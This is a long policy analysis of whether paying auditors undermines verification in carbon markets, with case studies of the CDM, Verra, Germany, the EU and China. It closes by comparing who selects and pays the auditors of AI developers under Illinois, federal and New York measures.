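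Bureau Veritas Certification (BVC) is a useful comparison because the Board is not known to have ordered a spot-check of it. WWF and Öko-Institut's *Rating for Designated Operational Entities Accredited under the Clean Development Mechanism* (2009) reported that the Board had registered 24% of BVC's projects automatically. The share rose to 30% a year later without a suspension, although BVC had the worst grade in both years. Schneider and Mohr found it astonishing that the Board had not spot-checked the verifier with the worst results.

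The overall decline could have causes other than careless verifiers. Schneider and Mohr suggest that the Board may have become stricter, and that the manual it adopted in November 2008 gave it more grounds to object. The Board sometimes issued new guidance only after a verifier had submitted a project, so the verifier could not have followed it. Demand for audits was also still growing, which may have stretched staff.

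The small rise in rejections is especially weak evidence. A 7% rejection rate among 915 projects is about 64 rejections. The Board rejected 14 Chinese wind farms in a dispute about whether China had lowered its subsidies because of the CDM. If all 14 rejections fall within the rating period, the rate without them is about 5.5%, slightly below the 2009 figure.

The ratings also measure whether verifiers agreed with the Board, not whether the emission cuts were real. If the Board missed a bad project, the verifier who approved it was not marked down. The ratings therefore can't prove that suspension failed, but they show no sign that it improved verifiers' work.

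### How a verifier could be wrong in 60% of projects

The Board wanted a system that would detect poor work without waiting for a scandal. It began work on one in 2007 and was still setting it up in 2010. Staff of the UN climate secretariat would record the faults they found in each verifier's submissions and give each fault a weight from 1 to 5. An inconsistency in the paperwork counted 1, and a failure to notice that a project was not additional counted 5. The main indicator was an average:

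indicator = total weight of the faults found ÷ number of requests processed

For registration requests, the Board set thresholds of 0.5 and 3.0. A verifier that reached 0.5 had to find the cause and correct it. At 3.0, the secretariat would send the Board a proposal for a spot-check.

If a verifier's only faults are misjudging additionality in 10 of every 100 projects, the total weight is 50 and the indicator is 0.5. The indicator reaches 3.0 only when the verifier misjudges additionality in 60 of the 100. Schneider and Mohr wanted much lower thresholds, because the existing ones contradicted the Board's stated aim of zero tolerance.

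The problem could be worse, because the secretariat can count only the faults it finds. If it finds half of them, a verifier that misjudges additionality in every project scores 2.5 and never triggers a spot-check on that ground alone. But a verifier that always judges additionality correctly reaches 3.0 if each of its submissions contains three small inconsistencies. The indicator could therefore lead assessors to check an untidy verifier before a lenient one, though the Board could still order a spot-check for other reasons.

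The Board's 2009 policy for this system included conflicts of interest and fraud among the categories of fault, but the plan the Board adopted three months later to carry out the policy omitted both. By 2011 the CDM Accreditation Panel was reviewing half-yearly reports on verifiers' performance, so the Board did eventually use the monitoring.

### The difficulty of suspending a large verifier

When the Board suspended DNV, the firm had validated nearly half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009). Verifiers were already scarce, so if DNV had stopped all work, many developers would have waited even longer.

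Those developers may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the earlier wind farm is waiting for 80,000 credits worth €10 each. At an interest rate of 8%, a 12-week delay costs its owner about €15,000, or three-quarters of the €20,000 audit fee in the earlier example. A developer that has promised to deliver credits by a certain date could lose far more. The CDM Accreditation Panel (2009) concluded that some harm to such projects was inevitable.

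The Board suspended DNV despite a shortage of verifiers, but the shortage probably helps explain why DNV could keep working. The more a scheme depends on one verifier, the milder that verifier's suspension has to be, and the largest verifiers may come to count on this. Once the shortage eased in 2009, the panel thought developers would still have enough choice if the Board suspended one or two verifiers.

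The panel also recommended clear criteria for suspension, partial suspensions covering one office or one kind of work, and alternative sanctions. Schneider and Mohr suggested fines, compulsory training and the replacement of excess credits, preferably triggered automatically. A fine would penalize the verifier without delaying its clients' credits, so a regulator could impose one even on a verifier it can't do without.

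### Liability for excess credits

The CDM's original rules provided for a much heavier penalty. If a review found serious faults in a verifier's report and the Board had issued too many credits as a result, the verifier had to replace the excess. Replacing the wind farm's 80,000 credits at €10 each would cost €800,000, about 17 times the €46,000 cost of the 12-week suspension. Schneider and Mohr found that no verifier had ever had to replace a credit, even though the Board had recorded severe faults.

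One obstacle was that the rules required the Board to suspend a verifier before it could use the liability procedure. A single bad report could therefore have led to both a suspension and a very large bill, which gave the Board a reason not to start the process. The Board later asked governments to reconsider this requirement, according to IISD.

In 2010 the Board consulted on a draft procedure. Jonathan Avis, chair of the verifiers' forum, wrote to the Board on the forum's behalf to object to the scope and degree of liability (Avis 2010). CDM Watch wanted verifiers to replace excess credits in full. In slides on the principles of liability, the UNFCCC secretariat, which served the Board, proposed that a verifier should pay if it had not applied a clear and known rule, but that nobody should pay if the rule was missing or unclear.

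That last principle is fair to verifiers, but many disputes about additionality arose because the rules were vague. In those cases, nobody would have replaced the credits under this principle, even if they represented no real reduction.

By 2012 the CDM Executive Board had narrowed the proposal further. Its *Recommendation of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2012), sent to governments for adoption at their Doha conference, made verifiers liable only for professional negligence or fraud. It covered only reports submitted from January 2013, and only for three years after submission. It excluded excess credits below the verifier's materiality threshold.

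A verifier that found an error in its predecessor's report could file a complaint for free, which would have given the CDM something like a back-check whenever a project changed verifiers. Outside groups had to pay a refundable $10,000 deposit, and their complaints would stay confidential. Campaigners and local residents often have the best reason to complain about a project, but a deposit of that size would have discouraged many of them.

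Even if governments had adopted this text unchanged, it would not have applied to any report that DNV, SGS, TÜV SÜD or KEMCO wrote before being suspended. The liability that the CDM's founders intended as a safeguard therefore did little to discipline verifiers in the years when the Board was suspending them.

### Verra and the Chinese rice projects

In more recent cases, a private registry has imposed the penalties. In August 2024 Verra rejected 37 projects in China that claimed to cut methane from rice fields by changing how farmers managed water. It found that the developers had overstated the area of the fields, wrongly registered projects as small-scale, and failed to show that the projects were additional or that farmers had carried them out as described. Verra had already issued 4.56 million credits to 25 of the projects.

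The auditors had not raised concerns. Carbon Pulse's *Verra suspends four VVBs involved in rice carbon over-crediting scandal* (2025) reports that Verra acted after a whistleblower questioned the projects' integrity. ("VVB", for validation/verification body, is Verra's term for a verifier.) Verra gave the four verifiers 15 days to produce a plan to prevent such failures. It found their plans inadequate and, in March 2025, suspended them from auditing farming, forestry and other land-use projects.

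Verra (2025) announced that three of them, China Classification Society Certification Company, China Quality Certification Center and CTI Certification, could not audit such projects anywhere in the world. The fourth, TÜV Nord, lost this work only in China. TÜV Nord had received the best grade in both Öko-Institut ratings and had passed a CDM spot-check in 2010, so a clean record in one scheme did not guarantee good work in another.

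At first, Verra's terms were tougher on clients than the CDM's. According to Verra's *Suspension of VVBs Involved in Rice Cultivation Projects in China*, it would refuse even requests that developers had already filed if a suspended verifier had done that type of audit. The developers had to hire another verifier and restart the audit. Such terms give developers a strong reason to avoid a verifier that Verra might suspend. Defenders of client payment think the market should work this way.

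But some developers complained, and later in 2025 Verra agreed to review some of those requests. The developer must have filed all the documents and paid the fees before the suspension. The audit team's leader must not have worked on the rejected rice projects, and the verifier needed the proper accreditation and Verra's approval for such work. The exception was reasonable for clients who had done nothing wrong, but it also reduced the consequences of having hired a suspended verifier.

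Verra sought compensation for the excess credits from the developers, not the auditors. Its *Update on Compensation for VCU from Rejected Rice Cultivation Projects* (January 2025) reported that about 4 million credits, close to nine-tenths of the total, were still outstanding.

In December 2025, Verra (2025) rejected four other projects in China and began to review 45 more over allegations about the authenticity of government approval documents. REDD-Monitor, in *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China*, identified the auditors of the four as CTI and TÜV Nord. Verra had started looking into these projects in November 2024, before it suspended either firm, so they don't show that the suspensions failed. They also don't prove that the auditors were lenient. A good forgery can fool an honest auditor, although an auditor can ask the authority that supposedly issued a document whether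 it is genuine.

In 2026 Verra reinstated eight other Chinese projects after its reviews and then several more, the latest by 30 September. That year it also published its first results on verifiers' performance, based on reviews it closed in 2025. Developers can now compare verifiers before hiring one, though a developer with a weak project may use the results to look for the least demanding one.

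### Germany's fuel-sector projects

German fuel companies could meet part of their legal climate targets by paying for upstream emission reductions, which are cuts made before crude oil reaches the refinery. Many of the projects were in China. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt (UBA), approved them after German verifiers validated them. A paper in the Bundestag, the German parliament, states that the agency made no checks of its own because it trusted the verifiers.

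In 2024 the agency was examining 40 of the 69 projects it had approved in China, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany suspects serious environmental crime in Chinese CO2 reduction projects*. The broadcaster ZDF claimed that more than a quarter of the projects were fake and valued the suspected fraud at over €600 million. The government closed the scheme to new projects from 1 July 2024, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German environment minister promises better fraud prevention*.

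The agency then hired an international law firm to inspect sites in China. By September 2024, only five of the 21 projects under inspection had given its representatives unlimited access, according to Insurance Journal's *Germany Cracks Down on China Green Fraud in Deepening Scandal* (2024). The agency also reported on eight projects. It found serious legal and technical inconsistencies in seven and disqualified the eighth because it had started too early. If a regulator had visited even a small random sample of sites before approving projects, it might have discovered the problem years earlier.

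The matter went beyond accreditation when Berlin's public prosecutor began a criminal investigation. Investigators searched the offices of three verifiers, Verico, Müller-BBM Cert and TÜV Rheinland's energy and environment company. They were investigating 17 managers and employees on suspicion of what Insurance Journal translates as "joint commercial fraud".

A criminal case threatens the people who sign the opinions as well as their firm, so it should frighten a dishonest auditor far more than a 12-week suspension would. But prosecutors have to prove intent, so they can't convict an auditor who was merely careless or unconsciously biased. Most of the faults the CDM's Board recorded would not interest them.

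As in the CDM, it has been hard to settle who should make up for the false reductions. In June 2026 the campaign group Initiative Klimabetrug Stoppen was still calling for a full investigation and a rule to compensate for wrongly issued certificates, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, *Aufklärung des Betrugs bei Upstream-Emissions-Reduktionen (UER)* (2025).

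## Whether the fault lies in the payment or in what is verified

Suspensions, fines and prosecutions only work if somebody can tell a bad opinion from a good one. For the coal plant in the earlier examples, an inspector can still do that years later by checking the fuel supplier's invoices and using the plant's electricity sales to work out the least coal it could have burned. The plant's 100,000 tonnes of coal hold about 694,000 megawatt-hours of heat. If it sold 264,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, it turned 38% of that heat into power, which is ordinary for a coal plant. If it had reported only half the coal, the same sales would imply an efficiency of 76%, far higher than any coal plant achieves.

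An offset project leaves no such trail. A forest project earns credits for trees that somebody would otherwise have cut down, and once the project exists, nobody can observe what would have happened to the forest without it. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast, Giles points out that you can't take a sample to find out how much carbon a project saved. The host quotes Giles's paper with Coglianese, which describes credits as "deducting what you hope happens from what you guess would have happened".

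Payment by the firm and the difficulty of checking some claims are hard to separate as causes of lenient verification, because each makes the other worse. A back-check exposes a lenient verifier only if the second measurement can contradict the first. Two auditors can disagree about a forest's future without either being provably wrong, so a verifier who is lenient about such a claim risks very little, and even a small fee can sway them.

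### An auditor with nothing to gain

Changing who pays the auditor doesn't make it easier to tell whether a project would go ahead without credits. Suppose 100 projects apply, and 60 of them would go ahead anyway. An auditor that doesn't depend on the developers judges 70% of each group correctly. It passes 28 of the 40 projects that need the credits and 18 of the other 60, so 39% of the projects it passes don't deserve credits. If a lenient auditor passed every project, that share would be 60%.

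The honest auditor does much better in this example, but only because it is right 70% of the time. If it were right 55% of the time, 55% of the projects it passed would be undeserving, which is hardly better than approving everything. If every rejected developer reapplies once and the auditor, still right 70% of the time, judges the project afresh, the undeserving share of passed projects rises from 39% to 46%.

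### A hydropower project on paper

Most of the CDM's renewable energy projects had to show additionality through an investment analysis, which *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) describes. The developer calculates the project's internal rate of return (the yearly return on the money invested) with and without income from credits. The project counts as additional if the return is below a benchmark without the credits and above it with them.

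A hypothetical hydropower plant costs €30 million to build and €500,000 a year to run. It operates for 25 years and sells power at €40 a megawatt-hour. The benchmark is 10%. Each megawatt-hour earns 0.8 credits, worth €10 each.

| | Electricity sold per year | Net income per year | Rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer expects | 100,000 MWh | €3.50 million | 10.8% |
| The application, without credits | 80,000 MWh | €2.70 million | 7.5% |
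| The application, with credits | 80,000 MWh | €3.34 million | 10.1% |

The plant is profitable without the credits, but on paper it seems to need them. The 20% cut in output is realistic, since Schneider and Mohr report that a number of Chinese hydropower projects assumed, without a credible justification, that they would deliver 20–25% less electricity to the grid than they generated.

A much smaller change would have been enough. If the developer assumes 5% less output, the return without credits falls just below 10%. Honest engineers could easily differ by that much about future rainfall, so a verifier that accepts the lower figure may be favouring its client or may simply agree with the estimate.

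The electricity meter later records how much the plant sells, but by then the Board has registered the project. If the plant sells all 100,000 megawatt-hours and earns credits on them, its owner's return is about 13.8% a year.

### Why the CDM's Board rejected projects

Schneider and Mohr found that the Board cited a failure to show additionality in about 80% of the projects it rejected. In about 60%, it thought the developer had not properly supported key figures in the investment analysis, such as electricity output, the cost of capital, and the prices of products and inputs. Interviewees confirmed that manipulation of these analyses was a major problem.

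Verifiers had approved every one of these projects, so additionality was where they and the Board disagreed most. But the percentages cover only the projects that the Board caught, about 7% of those it decided on. They also don't show why a verifier accepted a doubtful figure. There was evidence of pressure in TÜV SÜD's case, but in other cases the verifier may have lacked the knowledge or data to object.

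Some of the fault lay in the rules. The Board let developers ignore government support for clean energy introduced after 2001, because it didn't want to discourage governments from adopting climate policies. A wind farm that a new subsidy had made profitable could therefore count as additional, and a verifier that followed the rules had to accept it. Paying the verifier differently would not have solved this dilemma, which Schneider and Mohr thought might be impossible to solve.

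### The 95 overclaimed projects

Critics of having clients pay their auditors often cite Giles and Coglianese's study of 95 Verra projects. They chose forest, rice and cookstove projects that Verra or peer-reviewed research had already found to be seriously overclaiming, and identified the auditors. Transparency International U.S. reports that 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects. In a reply published by REDD-Monitor, Giles and Coglianese put the count at 21 of 33 auditors, across 305 audits. That is about three audits per project, so the count probably includes later verifications as well as validations.

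Because 64% of the auditors worked on at least one of these 95 projects, it is unlikely that one or two careless firms caused the trouble. But the figure doesn't show that auditors did worse on these projects than on others. If 95 projects each picked one of 33 equally busy auditors at random, about 95% of the auditors would work on at least one project, however good they were. Real auditors are not equally busy, which lowers the expected share, but 64% could still be quite normal for any 95 Verra projects.

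Researchers could compare these 95 projects with 95 sound ones of the same types and ages to see whether the same auditors appear as often. To learn whether payment matters, they would also need projects where someone other than the audited firm hired and paid the auditor, and the original 95 include none.

Verra counted differently and found that four auditors had done most of the validations with known problems. This count has the same weakness, since those four may also do most of the validations of sound projects. In the CDM, for example, four companies handled over 70% of applications. Verra adds that the 95 projects are less than 4% of those it has validated, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody has shown that the other 2,390 or so were sound.

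The overclaiming also had different causes. Verra blames alleged fraud by a developer's former chief executive for the cookstove cases and outdated calculation rules for many of the forest ones. Giles and Coglianese answer that the causes don't matter, because auditors signed off regardless. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls auditors a guarantee, but the right remedy depends on the cause. The rice developers had overstated the area of their fields, which an auditor can measure. Four auditors approved the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, which Giles says received up to 30 times the credits it deserved, but those credits depended on assumptions about what would have happened to the forest without the project.

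### Wind farms that didn't need the money

Calel and colleagues found a partial way around the missing counterfactual. They collected data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for CDM credits. They compared wind farms with each other instead of estimating each one's profits. For each registered farm, they looked for one without credits in the same state and year that was smaller, less windy and farther from a grid connection. If a developer had built the worse project without credits, the better one would very likely have been built without them too.

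A 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, received CDM support in 2011. That same year, a developer finished a 7.5-megawatt wind farm at Surajbari, ten miles away, without that support. The smaller site was three miles farther from a substation, and the researchers expected it to produce about 5% less power per megawatt.

They found such a counterpart for 257 of the 476 registered wind farms, and those 257 accounted for 52% of the credits. The method misses profitable wind farms that have no worse neighbour to compare them with, so the true share is probably higher. If polluters used all of those farms' credits in place of their own cuts, global emissions rose by 28 million tonnes.

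Large wind farms may have hidden costs that make them less profitable than they look. To account for this, the researchers compared sites in the same village, or with turbines from the same manufacturer, and the CDM still did poorly. In their main analysis, it gave more credits to projects that didn't need them than a lottery would have. The result is weaker if developers would have built smaller wind farms without the credits. Wasted credits then fall to about a third of the main estimate, and a lottery does better than the CDM only about 30% of the time.

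The verifiers' fees cannot be the main reason the result was worse than a lottery, because verifiers asked the Board to register practically every project that the host country had approved. The pattern must have come mainly from which projects applied and won their government's approval. Applying was expensive, and there is evidence that developers had to secure finance first, which favoured projects that were already attractive.

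The Board, which developers neither chose nor paid, did not correct the problem either. It approved over 95% of the requests it received. Between September 2004 and December 2013 it had to decide on about five requests per working day, and nearly 15 a day in the busiest year. However, the Board is an imperfect example of a disinterested auditor, because it relied on the verifiers' reports and its members came from countries with projects to promote. An analysis of 1,000 early projects, which Calel and colleagues cite, found that the Board favoured applications from its members' own countries.

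There are also signs that payment mattered. According to a leaked 2008 diplomatic cable from Mumbai, quoted by Calel and colleagues, one verifier urged companies to think of "innovative" ways to qualify. This account is second-hand, but one would expect a firm to talk to its customers this way.

The study also suggests that additionality is easier to assess than it first appears. The researchers used a site's size, wind and distance from the grid, and the results hardly changed when they compared each wind farm only with ones finished in the previous 12 months. A validator could have made much the same comparison. Schneider and Mohr had already proposed judging projects by how common their technology was in the country, which would have given an honest verifier something to check besides the developer's spreadsheet.

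### When the rules credit the wrong thing

In VoxDev's *Paying to pollute* (2025), Chen, Ryan and Xu report that Chinese manufacturers with registered CDM projects had forecast a 20% fall in emissions, but their emissions rose by 49% over four years. Emissions at firms whose applications failed rose by 25%.

The researchers attribute about 70% of the 49% rise to the kind of firm that applied, since fast-growing firms were more likely to take part. The rest came from the new equipment, which encouraged firms to produce more by making production cheaper. These shares depend on the researchers' model of how firms invest. But if they are roughly right, emissions could rise even after a project that needed the credits. A verifier could honestly confirm that the firm needed the money and that the equipment worked, even though the promised cut in emissions had not happened.

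### The same rules, but different auditors

If counterfactual claims were simply impossible to judge, all auditors would do about equally badly. They didn't in Joint Implementation, the CDM's sister scheme for countries that had their own Kyoto emission caps. There too the audited side chose and paid its auditors. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, cite a study of a random sample of projects:

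| Additionality claims in approved projects | Bureau Veritas Certification | Other auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Not plausible | 77% | 12% |
| Questionable | 17% | 46% |
| Neither | 6% | 42% |

Bureau Veritas had audited the projects behind 78% of the scheme's credits, and its market share grew over time. Critics of client payment would predict this if developers were looking for the most lenient auditor. Bureau Veritas may also have attracted the weakest projects, in which case the table exaggerates how much its judgement differed from that of its rivals.

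The other auditors evidently recognised, or at least avoided, most of the implausible claims, but 58% of the projects they passed still made claims that were questionable or worse. Stricter auditing seems to remove the obviously bad projects and leave many whose claims nobody can settle.

### Measured emissions in the EU

Firms in the EU ETS pay their own verifiers, but the verifiers check data on fuel and chimney gas rather than an estimate of what emissions would have been without a project. In 2024, regulators rejected about 0.4% of the installation reports that verifiers had checked. For offsets, Romm and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of nearly a billion tonnes of credits, which found that fewer than one in six represented a real cut. Clients pay the verifier in both cases, so payment alone can't explain the difference.

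The two figures measure different things, since regulators count the reports they reject, while the researchers estimated what the projects had achieved. A fairer test would be to re-measure a random sample of EU plants without warning. Still, errors as large as those in offsets would be hard to hide in the EU, for the same reason that the coal plant can't halve its reported fuel.

Being able to measure emissions doesn't prevent false reports unless someone repeats the measurements. The pollution in Gujarat could be measured, but auditors paid by the plants still invented readings.

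### China's national carbon market

China's national market differs from the offset schemes in both what is verified and who pays the verifier. It began in 2021 with power stations, which mostly calculate their emissions from fuel. Provincial environment authorities organise the checks, and the emitter doesn't hire the verifier, under the national rules in *Administrative measures for carbon emissions trading (Trial Implementation)* (2021), translated by China Energy Portal. The authorities normally hire outside firms with public money, as Beijing and Hubei did in their early local markets. In 2023 they used 92 verification agencies with 2,702 staff for the power sector, according to the *Progress Report of China's National Carbon Market (2024)* (2024) from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment.

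Cities with their own carbon markets have similar arrangements. In Chongqing, the finance bureau funds verification under the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市碳排放权交易管理办法（试行）* (2023), and the environment bureau selects and grades the verifiers.

In March 2022 the environment ministry accused four private firms of fraud or negligence (S&P Global, 2022). Two of them provided services to the emitters. Zhongtan Nengtou, a consultancy, allegedly forged coal test reports and advised power companies to submit fake coal samples. It promised in its contracts to turn clients' losses on allowances into profits. Liaoning Dongmei, a laboratory, allegedly put false dates on its reports of the coal's carbon content.

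The other two, SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo, were verifiers. The ministry said that the people who signed SinoCarbon's reports had not done the checking, and that Qingdao Xinuo's staff mainly walked around the sites and took pictures. Qingdao Xinuo had also claimed to have checked original coal records that didn't exist. SinoCarbon blamed Covid quarantine rules and said that companies had deceived it with false documents.

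The worst falsification was at firms that served the emitters, while the ministry accused the verifiers mainly of failing to check. Only four firms were involved, and a verifier may also hope to sell consulting to the emitters it checks, so these cases can't show how well public payment works in general.

A fake sample that lowered the measured carbon content of the invented coal plant's fuel by 10% would cut its reported emissions by 22,500 tonnes. At the market price at the end of March 2026, about 80 yuan a tonne, that would save the plant 1.8 million yuan. Some regions re-tested stored coal in 2023, but a re-test catches a false report only if the stored coal is the same coal the plant burned.

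The Chinese government responded mostly with more checks and heavier penalties. In August 2023 the country's highest court and top prosecutors made clear that verifiers, consultants and laboratories could face criminal charges for falsifying carbon data. New national regulations that took effect in May 2024 provide for fines, confiscation of profits and bans from the business. They also allow local authorities to inspect both emitters and the firms that serve them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Releases Carbon Allowance Trading Regulations* (2024).

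Power companies now submit their main fuel data every month, and three levels of government review it. The ministry also cut the number of formulas for power stations from 27 to 12 and replaced some complicated calculations with direct readings, such as the amount of electricity generated. This leaves less room for judgement, regardless of who pays the verifier.

Between 2021 and mid-2024, the ministry sent inspectors to about 538 emitters. Authorities imposed 54 penalties, which together with cancelled allowances were worth 1.4 billion yuan. The ministry reports that verifiers found about 36% fewer faults in 2023 than in 2022. Emitters may have improved, or verifiers may have checked less carefully. Provincial authorities rated 99.7% of the verifiers' work acceptable, but a pass rate that high does little to show which explanation is right.

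By 2025 China's national carbon market covered 3,378 emitters, including steel, cement and aluminium plants, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon market maintains stable operation in 2025* (2026). *2026年一季度碳交易市场运行与政策盘点* (2026), a market review from DICP, a Chinese research institute, explains that these three newly added industries received allowances for 2024 equal to their verified emissions. They would therefore have gained nothing by under-reporting that year. In 2026 they face real shortages and surpluses for the first time, which will be a better test of their verifiers.

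Beijing still scores the verification reports in its own market, and it publishes the overall results under the Beijing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *北京市碳排放单位核查工作质量检查要求* (2026).

### How much each cause explains

| Who pays the verifier | Emissions that can be measured again | Cuts against a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| The audited side | Gujarat's old system: many false reports. EU ETS: few rejections | CDM, Joint Implementation, Verra: widespread overclaiming |
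| Someone else | Gujarat's reform: about 80% less false reporting. China: careless verifiers, falsified inputs | No large test |

Payment and weak checking together explain most of the false reporting in Gujarat of emissions that can be measured again. The same firms reported more honestly once both changed. China's experience suggests that changing who pays the verifier is not enough if nobody checks the verifier's work.

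For offsets, the nature of the claim and the rules for judging it probably explain more of the doubtful approvals than payment does. Joint Implementation provides a very rough estimate. Among sampled projects, 94% of those that Bureau Veritas approved made implausible or questionable claims, against 58% for the other auditors. If Bureau Veritas had applied the others' standard, more than half of its doubtful projects would still have passed. This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Clients also paid the other auditors, so payment may explain some of the 58% too, while Bureau Veritas may have been given worse projects.

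Payment still matters for offsets because it pushes doubtful judgements in the client's favour. Nobody has assigned auditors at random to a large group of offset projects and compared their decisions with those of client-paid auditors. Until someone does, it is safer to restrict credits to claims that a second auditor could check before changing who pays.

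## Who would choose and pay the auditors of AI developers

In 2026 US lawmakers wrote several audit duties for AI developers into laws and bills. The developer nearly always picks and pays the auditor, as firms do with the verifiers who check their emissions. The measures differ on who may work as an auditor, what the auditor judges and who sees the report first.

### The Illinois audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law to require such audits, Illinois's SB 315, in early July 2026. Earlier laws on advanced AI in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois duty starts on 1 January 2028, so no developer has to commission an audit yet. The duty will apply to firms that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶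 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These developers must publish a framework describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Every year, each developer hires an auditor to check whether it has followed its framework and met the law's other disclosure duties.

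The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to be competent, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the audit's results. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Under the rule on fees, an AI developer can still give next year's contract to another auditor, as a firm can with its emissions verifier. The rule therefore doesn't change q in the earlier formula, the chance that an auditor loses the client because of an adverse report.

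The act also leaves "financial interest" undefined. Article 43 of the EU's verification rules bars a firm that helped draft a plant's monitoring plan from verifying the plant's emissions. In Illinois, a consultancy that helped write a developer's framework could argue that it has no financial interest in the developer, and then audit its own work.

Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

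*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits test companies against their own standards. A developer that promises less can therefore pass more easily. But an auditor can usually determine whether a developer kept a specific promise. If the developer's framework commits it to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether the test records exist.

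### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) are the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day and that it had gone no further by September. It appears not to have had a committee vote since. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

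The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two audits. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit, but the auditor would not need a license. The audit rules match those in Illinois almost word for word, including the bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result.

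A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. Unlike the compliance auditor, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

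Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time improves on the EU ETS, where the verifier gives its opinion to the client. The developer couldn't withhold a bad report or replace the IVO before officials saw it. But it could still argue with the assessors while they wrote the report, and hire a different IVO for the next one.

The bill doesn't specify who pays the IVO, but the developer presumably would, since it has to "retain" one. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay on the website of the legal research institute LawAI, interprets this and similar proposals the same way.

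### Getting and losing an IVO license

To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary's rules would require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and how they earn revenue, and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

If the Under Secretary read "independent" strictly, no organization that depends on developers' fees could qualify, so the rules would have to set a limit on that dependence. One option is to cap the share of income that an IVO may earn from a single client. But if only four developers were large enough to need an IVO, an IVO that earned equal fees from all four would get 25% of its audit income from each. A cap below 25% would therefore rule out any IVO without another source of income.

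The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license on any of six grounds:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it has verified fail to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
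- It breaks its other duties, such as those on reporting.

The ground about failed models is unusually strict, because it doesn't require proof that the IVO was careless or dishonest. An IVO can avoid it only by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. An IVO that finds a flaw is therefore safer reporting it than hiding it.

Someone has to discover the failure first, though. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a model meets that standard as widely as two verifiers disagree about the future of a forest. A lenient IVO would therefore be hard to prove wrong, even though its assessment covers what the public most needs to know. The compliance audit can be settled more firmly, but it checks only whether developers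 kept their own promises.

The bill would let the Under Secretary order a further assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, which is close to a back-check. This would raise s, the chance of catching a lenient IVO, if a different IVO did the work, but the bill doesn't require a different one. It also leaves officials to decide whether to order a further assessment, rather than setting a share of reports to be repeated, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

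An IVO would have little to lose apart from its license. The bill's section on IVOs sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers but none for IVOs. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits after a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is sensible because damages from a disaster could exceed thousands of times an IVO's fee, and without it nobody would take the job. But this protection lowers L, the verifier's loss if someone catches it being lenient.

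The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any threats to their independence, and recommend changes. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, probably before any IVO had assessed a developer, because officials would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have a year after the first license to hire an IVO. The bill doesn't require the office to test whether IVOs' findings are accurate. Disclosures and annual reports might show that an IVO depends heavily on one client, but not whether it assessed that client too leniently.

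### New York's bill and the four audits compared

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could not add their own audit duties. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to override. That would leave little room for the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced six days after the federal one.

The New York bill would let developers choose any verifier until the end of 2028, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029 they could use only verifiers accredited by a state office. The verifier, rather than the developer, would write and publish the summary of its report. It would also check whether the developer's redactions were justified and whether the developer's public statements matched the findings.

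The state office could bar a verifier's employees from taking a job with an AI developer for some time after they leave. An auditor hoping to work for a developer might go easy on it even if someone else paid for the audit. The bill explicitly bans financial stakes only until 2029. After that, protection would depend on the office's accreditation rules.

| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO | New York bill |
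|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Not specified, presumably the developer | Developer |
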